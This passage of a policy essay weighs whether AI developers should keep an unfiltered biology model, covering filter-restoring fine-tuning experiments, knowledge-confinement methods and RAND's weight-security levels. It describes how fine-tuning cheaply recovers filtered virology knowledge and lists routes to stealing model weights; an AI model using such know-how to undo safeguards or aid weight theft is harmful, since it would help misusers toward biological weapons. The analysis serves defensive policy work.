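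By the same formula, the model is worth keeping only if its benefit to defenders exceeds q × r times the harm that the filter would otherwise prevent. That threshold is 3% of the harm in the 97% case and 30% with open publication. Nobody has good figures for the benefit or the harm, and a developer has little control over what kind of thief might take the weights.

The formula is unreliable when misusers differ greatly in the harm they could do. For example, one of 100 would-be misusers might be a state weapons programme responsible for 80% of the expected harm. If that state steals the model and tells nobody, the copy reaches 1% of misusers, and with q at 0.3 the formula gives a reassuring 99.7%. Measuring r by share of harm instead of share of misusers raises it to 0.8 and lowers the share kept to 76%, so the state's secrecy is little reassurance. Anthropic gave concern about well-resourced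 malicious actors seeking help with highly risky biology as one reason for Fable 5's broad safeguards. However, each misuser should be weighted by the extra harm it could do with the model, and a state with experienced virologists may gain less from the model than its resources suggest.

The formula counts only theft, so it also omits misuse of the specialist model by people who pass the vetting. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A vetting programme is designed to admit people with scientific training and a laboratory, so checks on identity and employer might not have kept these scientists out.

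## The view that a thief would gain little

Keeping a specialist model is easier to justify if a thief would gain little from it. Someone who wants an AI's help with hazardous biology can already download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and fine-tune it on whatever papers they can collect. They would still face months of laboratory work that no chatbot can do for them. On this view, someone who stole a specialist model would be in almost the same position.

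The evidence comes from research on related questions: how easily fine-tuning restores filtered knowledge, how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones, and how much a chatbot helps a beginner in the laboratory.

### Restoring what a filter removed

The clearest case of outsiders cheaply undoing a filter concerns Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), by a group from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and elsewhere, introduces a set of tests for such models called BioRiskEval. One test measures how well a model predicts more than 10 million genetic sequences from human viruses. Another compares the model's ranking of mutations with about 156,000 laboratory measurements of the mutants' performance. The last uses 369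 records of how lethal influenza A strains were in mice.

Fine-tuning restored sequence prediction fastest. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on viruses from a single genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. After 50 steps, or about 43 minutes of one high-end chip's time, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA like that in its original training data. Recovery was much slower when the researchers held back a whole genus. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps cut the model's error score by about 20%, but the model still predicted these viruses less well than harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference to the score.

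The mutation test gives a score of 0 for a ranking unrelated to the measurements and 1 for a perfect one. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not filter dangerous viruses out of its training data. But the researchers got almost as high a score, 0.159, without fine-tuning Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula to its internal signals. The same approach predicted the lethality of influenza strains with a correlation of 0.46, and fine-tuning improved that by only 5%. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model had probably learned something about dangerous viruses anyway. Presumably it learned this from data on the rest of biology, since viruses depend on the cells they infect.

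Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, the run that restored the mutation score would cost less than $90. Stealing an unfiltered version of Evo 2 would save an attacker that money and some effort. The effort may be shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that leaving data out of Evo 2 slows adversaries but doesn't stop them, and that AI coding assistants now supply some of the skill that fine-tuning used to require.

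However, the restored ability was weak. In a blog post on the study, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a score of around 0.2 on the mutation test far too low for reliable misuse. The experiment shows that an attacker can cheaply recover a modest skill. A stronger unfiltered model might have skills that cost much more to recover, but results from Evo 2 can't establish whether it would.

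Language models may also behave differently. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has sometimes held up against fine-tuning in language models, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that an attacker would find hazardous text harder to collect than virus genomes. The genomes sit in public databases in a standard format, and related species have similar genomes, so a model learns a good deal about the rest from a few examples. Hazardous text is scattered across journals and theses, and a paper on one technique may reveal little about another.

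OpenAI reduced the amount of biology in the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from August 2025. It expected the model to do worse on biology than o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. According to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. The paper suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by training the biology back in. By the same reasoning, a thief would have gained little from a version of gpt-oss with all the biology left in. The result may only mean that OpenAI's filter was mild, since O'Brien and colleagues measured a clear gap with a stricter one.

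Fine-tuning a filtered model also requires its weights. If the developer keeps its filtered public model on its own servers, an outsider who wants a model with the missing knowledge has to fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model. The quality of the available open-weight models then matters more than how well filtering withstands fine-tuning.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is among the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

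Government testers have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026)). In April, CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

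Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private. CAISI's figures also show a larger gap on a private test. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers may be training their models towards the public tests, or long software tasks may be harder to catch up on than textbook science. If the second explanation is right, open-weight models lag less in scientific knowledge than the overall figures suggest.

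Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in biology alone. SecureBio uses a general figure of about four months when it discusses biological safeguards. For hacking, the other main field of concern, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reported a similar figure in October. UK AISI warns that its results cannot support conclusions about other abilities, so they are a poor guide to virology.

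An open-weight model can substitute for a stolen one only if it will answer sensitive questions, and most will. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 open and closed models responded to 542 questions written by experts. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the questions that SecureBio thinks a public model should decline, but the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals.

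### How long a stolen model stays valuable

A stolen model keeps its advantage until open-weight models catch up with it. The time left is roughly the open-weight lag minus the model's age when the thief takes it:

| Open-weight lag | Stolen on the day of release | Stolen 3 months after release | Stolen 6 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | None |
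| 8 months | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The thief needs part of the stolen model's lead to set the model up. A biological project also takes a long time. If it takes two years and the lead lasts four months, the thief has a better model than everyone else for a sixth of the project. Stealing a model before its release would lengthen the lead.

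If these figures hold for biology, a theft mostly brings misuse forward by a few months, which could still do harm. UK AISI describes the lag in hacking as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than software patches, so biosecurity would probably suffer more from losing the same number of months.

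The calculation also assumes that open-weight developers keep catching up in the hazardous field, but Moonshot, one of the leading ones, has said it is holding back in hacking. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the company removed data on hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it does not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of AI hacking. The model's 93-day lag in general ability therefore doesn't show how far it lags in hacking. Similar restraint in virology would prolong a stolen unfiltered model's lead there. However, Moonshot's announcement is about hacking, not virology, and anyone who downloaded the earlier Kimi K3 still has it.

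### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

A thief whose main difficulty is working with cells and viruses by hand would gain little from even a model far ahead of the alternatives. The largest test of this idea is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, without protocols or any teaching beyond safety training. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

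The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

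The secondary results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was slightly wider, and significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which was not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it.

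The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

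The trial's comparison probably overstates what a thief would gain. It compared strong AI with no AI, whereas a thief would be replacing a filtered or open-weight model with a somewhat better one. If AI helped novices only a little in 2025, that improvement presumably would have helped them even less.

But models have improved a lot since then, and the people most likely to use a stolen specialist model well are not novices. In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and it outscored every expert who had taken the test. Three SecureBio scientists then spent about 22 hours questioning the model. They thought its refusals probably limited how much it helped beginners, but that it might still help experienced people find the obstacles in a project and choose a direction. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a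 later OpenAI model, describes "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although the experts still had to make up for the model's limited judgement.

AI agents can also do more of the computer work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests them on biology tasks that used to require experienced scientists, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 and other leading models outperformed the median expert. One task is to write code for a laboratory robot, which might help make up for a lack of manual skill. The robot still needs a laboratory, though, and NTI judges in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that the gap between what AI can compute and what it can physically carry out remains a significant constraint.

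None of this newer work repeats Hong and colleagues' experiment with experts as the participants, and no published trial appears to have measured how much more trained virologists achieve at the bench with a current model than colleagues without one. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, which a trained molecular biologist would have been more likely to notice.

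There is also historical evidence against the claim that knowledge is not the obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motive when it tried to use anthrax as a weapon in 1993, and it failed partly because it used the wrong strain of the bacterium. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy article from The Counterfactual, takes this as evidence that expertise has been the limiting factor for would-be bioterrorists. A good model might well correct that kind of mistake. This is one case, and the cult also had production problems, so it shows that missing knowledge can stop an attack but not how often it does.

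### What different thieves would gain

A state with its own weapons programme already has virologists and laboratories. It can also fine-tune an open-weight model on its own classified documents, which no outsider could collect. It should therefore gain little basic knowledge from the stolen weights. But its staff are the kind of experts who seem to get the most out of a strong model, and it can afford the chips to run one. The most plausible gain is a few months of faster work, which is small for a programme that has run for decades.

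A criminal or terrorist group is more likely than a state to lack the knowledge. If it had money, a laboratory and one or two people with some training, a specialist model could save it from serious errors, and it would be better placed to benefit than the novices in the trial. But it is unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended developer, so it would probably have to buy the weights or recruit an insider. It could instead download an open-weight model for free without attracting attention, so a group that chose theft would be taking a large risk only for the specialist model's additional capabilities.

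If the weights leaked to the public, most people who downloaded them, unlike Hong and colleagues' participants, would not have free use of a laboratory and its supplies. Many could not run a frontier-sized model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. A hobbyist might therefore get more use from a small model released the following year than from the large leaked one.

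In a public leak, the number of people who get the file matters more than the average gain. Suppose that 100,000 people download it and one in 1,000 has relevant laboratory training. Then 100 people would have some of the skills that the novices lacked, and the developer would know nothing about them. These figures are invented, but they show why a trial of novices cannot settle the risk of a public leak. Only a few of those 100 people would need to have bad intentions, although they could also have used an open-weight model.

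### What this would mean for filtering

If thieves would gain little because the knowledge is easy to get elsewhere, filtering the public model achieves little too. Suppose that open-weight models already give would-be misusers 80% of the help they could get from an unfiltered specialist model. Filtering the public model can then deny them only the remaining 20%, and stealing the specialist model can restore at most that 20%. The availability of the knowledge elsewhere reduces the filter's total protection, but doesn't change the share of it that survives a possible theft.

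A developer that fully accepted this argument would have trouble justifying the cost of two models. It could train one unfiltered model and rely on hosted safeguards, as Anthropic appears to do with Fable and Mythos. The argument that laboratory skill is the real obstacle also weakens the case for two models. If that is right, there is less reason to keep hazardous knowledge from people who lack the skill to use it.

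A narrower version of the view accepts that filtering is still useful. Someone who can steal weights from a leading developer can probably also set up and fine-tune an open-weight model, so the theft adds little to what they could already do. But many people who would ask a public chatbot a dangerous question would not go to that trouble, and a filter still stops them from getting a good answer. These people could use the stolen model if someone put it on a public website, but the harm would depend on how much better it was than the unfiltered open-weight models that people can already host in the same way.

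## The view that no complete unfiltered model should be kept

A developer that doubts it could protect an unfiltered specialist model might decide not to have one. It could still serve vetted users by pairing its filtered model with the hazardous knowledge in a separate form, such as a library of documents, a removable section of the network or a small add-on trained later. A thief might then steal only one of the pieces.

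Nobody appears to have argued in print that developers should guard against theft by keeping no complete unfiltered model. The researchers who developed the methods mostly wanted an efficient way to give different users different abilities, and some of them expect the developer to keep a complete model as well.

### Looking up hazardous documents

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give everyone the same filtered model but let only trusted users search databases of dual-use documents through it. To test whether a filtered model can use such documents, they took 1,000 abstracts of papers on subjects close to bioweapons and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions about them that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when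 it had them. O'Brien and colleagues think the best answers may combine the document with what a model already knows.

The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers supplied the right abstract each time. In real use the model would have to find the document first, and a model that knows little virology may be bad at choosing what to search for. Many of a scientist's questions also can't be answered from a single document. Working out why a diagnostic test fails on a new strain might take details from a dozen papers and experience that nobody wrote down. Looking up documents would help protein models such as ESM3 even less, since they learn to predict the effects of mutations from patterns across millions of sequences.

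O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can search for hazardous documents can read them, so the model probably adds little. They say this about misuse, but it also applies to defenders.

With this arrangement, a thief would target the document store. The papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attacks total little more than a gigabyte of plain text, less than a tenth of the size of their small models. A thief could read them without special chips, search them with an open-weight model, or fine-tune one on them. But if the store holds only published papers, stealing it mainly saves the thief the work of collecting them.

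A developer can also divide a document store far more easily than a model. It could give a vaccine group only the papers on its own virus and leave the most dangerous documents out of the store. A stolen login would then expose only that group's papers.

### Confining the knowledge to part of the network

A developer can try to control which part of the network learns from hazardous documents instead of leaving them out of the training data. Ordinary training adjusts weights throughout the network using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the text, so that selected text adjusts only a chosen part of the network.

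In one method for removing a subject, developers first add extra neurons to some layers of a new model. They then train the model on all the data, but for chosen words from the unwanted subject, they hold back learning in those layers' original neurons and let the extra ones learn. Finally, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the remaining model on ordinary text to repair the damage from the deletion.

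In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "influenza", and confined the learning from them to a small group of neurons. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model, and retrained it on two bioweapons-related documents as a mild attack. The model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts a text, was still 0.18 higher on similar documents than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the neurons had evidently learned much more of the subject than those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They think that neurons which have learned some virology also help to predict related text, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn from it.

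Absorption is useful because no filter finds every hazardous document. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests it with an improved method called selective gradient masking. The researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish part of the network, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them.

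They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved a small part for biology, consisting of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another. The training then treated articles differently:

- On biology articles, the whole model made the predictions but only the reserved part learned.
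- On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the rest learned to manage without it.
- On the remaining articles, everything learned as usual.

Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end removed the biology. An attacker then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one, as many as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after unlearning. Judged by the model's general knowledge, the method wasted about 5% of the computing power.

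Roland and colleagues give each subject its own module, a small extra network that runs beside the main one in every layer. Their models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and one training run replaced the five that filtering would have required. The method also works well when labels are missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, their model was as skilled in the removed subjects as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as skilled as one that was 85% of the way through.

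None of this prevents a complete model from existing. The hazardous part and the rest are trained together on the same machines, and the copies a developer saves during training would normally contain both, so a thief who took one would have the complete model. *Beyond Data Filtering* recommends keeping the complete version for trusted users. Roland and colleagues save on running costs by serving all users from one model and switching modules on or off, which would put the virology module on every public server. To guard against theft, a developer would have to delete the module from those servers and give up part of the saving.

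### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), starts from a finished model, whereas those methods require training a new one from scratch. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers then remove the new experts and use a light form of unlearning to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

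Jin and colleagues start with a complete model and keep one for authorised users, so one exists throughout. In the version built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back raises the score on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 80.8%.

The public version may also be less secure than the main result suggests. Jin and colleagues report that it scored only 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, without the life-science material. But they fine-tuned it with the new experts in place and removed them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it does not have those experts to absorb what it learns. In a control test closer to that situation, the researchers removed the experts first and then fine-tuned in the same way, and the score rose to 63.0%.

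The table gives the scores on hazardous biology after fine-tuning for all three models they tested. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | Complete version for authorised users | Public version, experts removed after fine-tuning | Public version, experts removed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 84.0% | 81.7% | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 84.5% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% |
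| Gemma 4 | 78.8% | 76.4% | 41.3% | 55.7% |

Much of the biology knowledge evidently stays in the rest of the network, since removing the new experts without the unlearning step left scores of 63% to 70%. An attacker might therefore get a good part of that knowledge by fine-tuning the public version, without stealing anything.

### Adding the knowledge later

A developer can avoid most of this risk by training only a filtered model and adding the hazardous knowledge afterwards. The developer freezes the filtered model's weights and trains a small set of extra weights on the restricted documents. These usually take the form of a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which adjusts a layer's calculations using far fewer weights than the layer contains. Roland and colleagues tested virology adapters on models with up to 5 billion weights. At every size, the results were close to those of a separate model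 trained with the virology data included.

The base model and the adapter still have to be in memory together while the adapter is training and whenever a vetted user asks a question. An intruder on those machines could take both. But the developer could store the two files in separate systems run by different staff, so that an intruder who reached one system would still lack the other file.

The drawback is that an adapter is small. In the 5-billion-weight model, Roland and colleagues' modules had about 351 million weights each, and they made the adapters a similar size. At two bytes per weight, an adapter of that size takes up about 0.7 gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 for the base model. It would fit easily on a phone, and a limit on outgoing data that delayed the theft of a full model might not stop it.

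An adapter is useless alone because it only adjusts the signals inside one particular model. A module should be useless alone too. Roland and colleagues' tests of DEMix, an older design with a separate network for each subject but no large shared one, provide some indirect evidence. On a set of children's stories, DEMix learned the subjects it was supposed to keep no better than an ordinary model does in the first 18% of its training. Roland and colleagues' own method reached 95%. They explain that each of DEMix's small networks had to learn basic language for itself from little data.

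The usefulness of a stolen add-on therefore depends on how easily the thief can get the filtered base model. If the developer has published the base model's weights, the thief needs to steal only the add-on, so the developer would have to guard that small file as carefully as a complete unfiltered model. If the base model is available only through the developer's servers, the thief has to steal it too. But it probably runs on many more machines than a specialist service would, and the developer has less reason to protect it because it contains less hazardous knowledge. An insider with access to both systems could take both files.

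### The removed documents as a target

All these arrangements need the hazardous documents, either to search or to train on. Even a developer that serves no vetted users has a collection of them, because it has filtered its training data.

How dangerous the removed documents are as a collection depends on how precise the filter is. A thief who took everything that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged would have to sort through a lot of ordinary biology. A more accurate filter would leave a smaller collection with a higher share of hazardous material. Improving the filter therefore helps the public model but makes the removed documents more attractive to steal. The filter's classifier also needs protection, since a thief could use it to find similar documents elsewhere.

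Stealing the documents is still less useful than stealing an unfiltered model, because the thief has to train a model on them, and that model may not fully match the unfiltered one.

A developer could delete the collection of removed documents and run the filter again if it ever needed them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, a small job compared with training a large model. The original training data would still contain the documents, but scattered among hundreds of millions of others. Deleting the collection would not work for a developer that offers document lookup, which needs a sorted collection at all times.

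### What vetted users would lose

Supporters of a specialist model can reply that these substitutes would give professionals a worse tool. The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond Data Filtering*, which measured the complete Wikipedia model before the researchers removed anything. With the settings that gave the best protection, the model had learned biology so poorly that an ordinary model could have reached the same level with 85% less computing power. Looser settings reduced this penalty to 30%, but removing the biology then worked slightly less well than filtering. A developer would have to choose between a better model for vetted users and a public model with the biology more thoroughly removed.

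Other methods reduce performance less. In tests on biology and hacking, Jin and colleagues' complete models scored between 2 and 6 percentage points below the originals after the same fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues' modules did about as well as models trained with the relevant data included. But these researchers tested multiple-choice answers or text prediction, which would not show whether a virologist would find the model noticeably worse at judging a new variant or planning a difficult experiment.

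Adapters may fall further behind when there is more to learn. Roland and colleagues trained theirs on little text, about 40 million tokens per subject for a model with 800 million weights, and acknowledge that this favours adapters. *Beyond Data Filtering* also cites evidence that models may learn less from text added after pretraining than from the same text during it. Roland and colleagues also found that switching on all four adapters at once made the model worse at virology than using the virology adapter alone, whereas their modules worked together without any loss. A scientist who needed both virology and specialised programming might therefore do better with modules, even though training them creates the complete model that the developer was trying to avoid.

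## How well the weights can be protected against states and insiders

The danger an unfiltered specialist model adds depends largely on how likely someone is to steal it. Developers and governments can discuss that likelihood in common terms using RAND's scale of weight protection, which runs from SL1 to SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be near the middle of the scale, where protection should keep out most criminals but not a determined state. A specialist model could be easier to protect than their general models because few people use it, or harder because its file may be small.

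### RAND's five classes of attacker

The scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then worked out what a developer would need to stop each class. The table simplifies the result, and its last column gives only examples.

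| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Strong logins, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; regular security testing |
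| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with some access | Few copies, closely watched; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while in use; far fewer people and connections |
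| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks; purpose-built hardware |

RAND also lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, steal logins, subvert the system that controls access, or bypass the main defences. They can tap data or networks through less obvious channels, break into a building, tamper with a supplier's product, or recruit and deceive staff. The ninth group covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. An attacker needs only one route that works, so a company with excellent network security but careless hiring is not at SL4.

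The researchers found a real attack on some digital system for most of the routes. They kept a few others because experts thought such attacks were likely soon or knew of secret cases. The experts then scored how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and they sometimes disagreed strongly. The levels are therefore informed judgements about what ought to work, and nobody has tested them by observing real state attacks on companies at each level.

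RAND concentrated on weights partly because it considers them easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many people use a model, but few need to read the whole file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, extends the scale to the techniques behind AI progress and finds them much harder to contain, because they exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. A store of hazardous documents, which a developer might keep instead of an unfiltered model, has some of the same weakness, because people have to read the documents to use them and a reader can photograph a page.

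RAND's estimate of the size of each attacker class, measured in people and months, may also be out of date because AI now does some of the attackers' work. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that the effort was part of a bug-hunting programme, and getting into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights. But a team of three is much closer in size to RAND's second class than to its fourth.

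States also have AI hacking tools. US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered program called Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026)). Those agencies have been defending themselves against foreign intelligence services for decades. A developer that met SL3 in 2024 and hasn't changed its security since probably no longer meets it.

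### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

No developer appears to have published what SL4 or SL5 would cost. RAND expected SL5, the top level, to require years of development and help from national security agencies, partly because some of the hardware did not exist. The SL5 Task Force formed to work out what SL5 would require in practice, and it is trying to shorten the development time.

At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a company would need isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to in order to protect its techniques. They think this would reshape how the company operates. Protecting weights should be less disruptive, since weights can stay in one place, while researchers who know the techniques leave work and talk to other people. But the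 buildings, the vetting and the checks on suppliers take a long time to arrange, so a developer that expects to need them has to start well before the model exists.

RAND's analysis also assumes that a frontier model has to be available online at all times, which makes it hard to isolate. A specialist model could do without constant availability. A thousand virologists could put up with limits that 100 million chatbot users would not, such as slow answers, a service that closes at night, or even a trip to a secure room. The developer could run the model at one site with a single narrow connection to the outside, and could carry in an updated base model without opening a new route out.

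Training a model is harder to isolate than using it. A frontier developer pretrains on a large cluster that many employees need to access, and if the training data is unfiltered, the unfiltered weights exist on that cluster for months. Holding the cluster to SL5 would slow down much of the company's research. The developer therefore has a practical reason to pretrain only the filtered model there and add the hazardous knowledge later at a small, secure site. This later training might need few enough chips to fit in one guarded room. The resulting specialist might be somewhat worse, but the complete model would never exist anywhere less secure than that site.

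### Which level an unfiltered biology model needs

Whether the weights can be protected well enough depends on whom the filter was meant to stop. The main worry may be malicious people with some training but little expertise. They are very unlikely to break into a developer themselves, so they would get the model only if someone else stole it and passed it on. Criminals and activists seem the most likely to do that, and SL3 should stop most of them.

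The earlier example of hoarders and publishers can be extended to show how much each security level might help. It assumed a 25% chance of theft by someone who keeps the copy secret and a 5% chance of theft by someone who publishes it, for an expected loss of 7.5% of the filter's protection. If moving up to SL3 cuts the publisher's chance to 1% and leaves the hoarder's unchanged, the expected loss falls to 3.5%. If SL4 then cuts the hoarder's chance to 5%, the loss falls to 1.5%. On these invented numbers, the step to SL3 reduces the loss more than the step to SL4, and it is much cheaper.

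Theft by a state that keeps the weights to itself is more dangerous if that state is likely to use biological weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. SL3 would not reliably stop the more capable of these states from stealing the weights. SL4 matters most for a specialist model that can do something such a state's own virologists cannot.

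SL3 therefore seems a sensible minimum for an unfiltered model that could substantially help people with ordinary scientific training, and SL4 for one that could stand in for rare experts. Some unfiltered models need neither. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its weights are public, as they already are for the small unfiltered model that EleutherAI released for research. A weak protein model may not justify a guarded site either.

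### What company policies and laws ask for

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026 sets two biology thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as centrally controlling third-party applications and software updates. These precautions sound closer to SL2 than SL3.

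A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and experts who might number only in the hundreds worldwide. It thinks adequate security for such a model would probably be roughly SL4, though the exact level would depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime.

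These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the lower threshold, it plans to keep or improve its current ASL-3 protections, which it expects to meet the recommendation. For the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but ASL-3 does not cover state attackers. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on how to detect them. A company could therefore follow Anthropic's plan and still hold a model of the more dangerous kind at a security level well below SL4.

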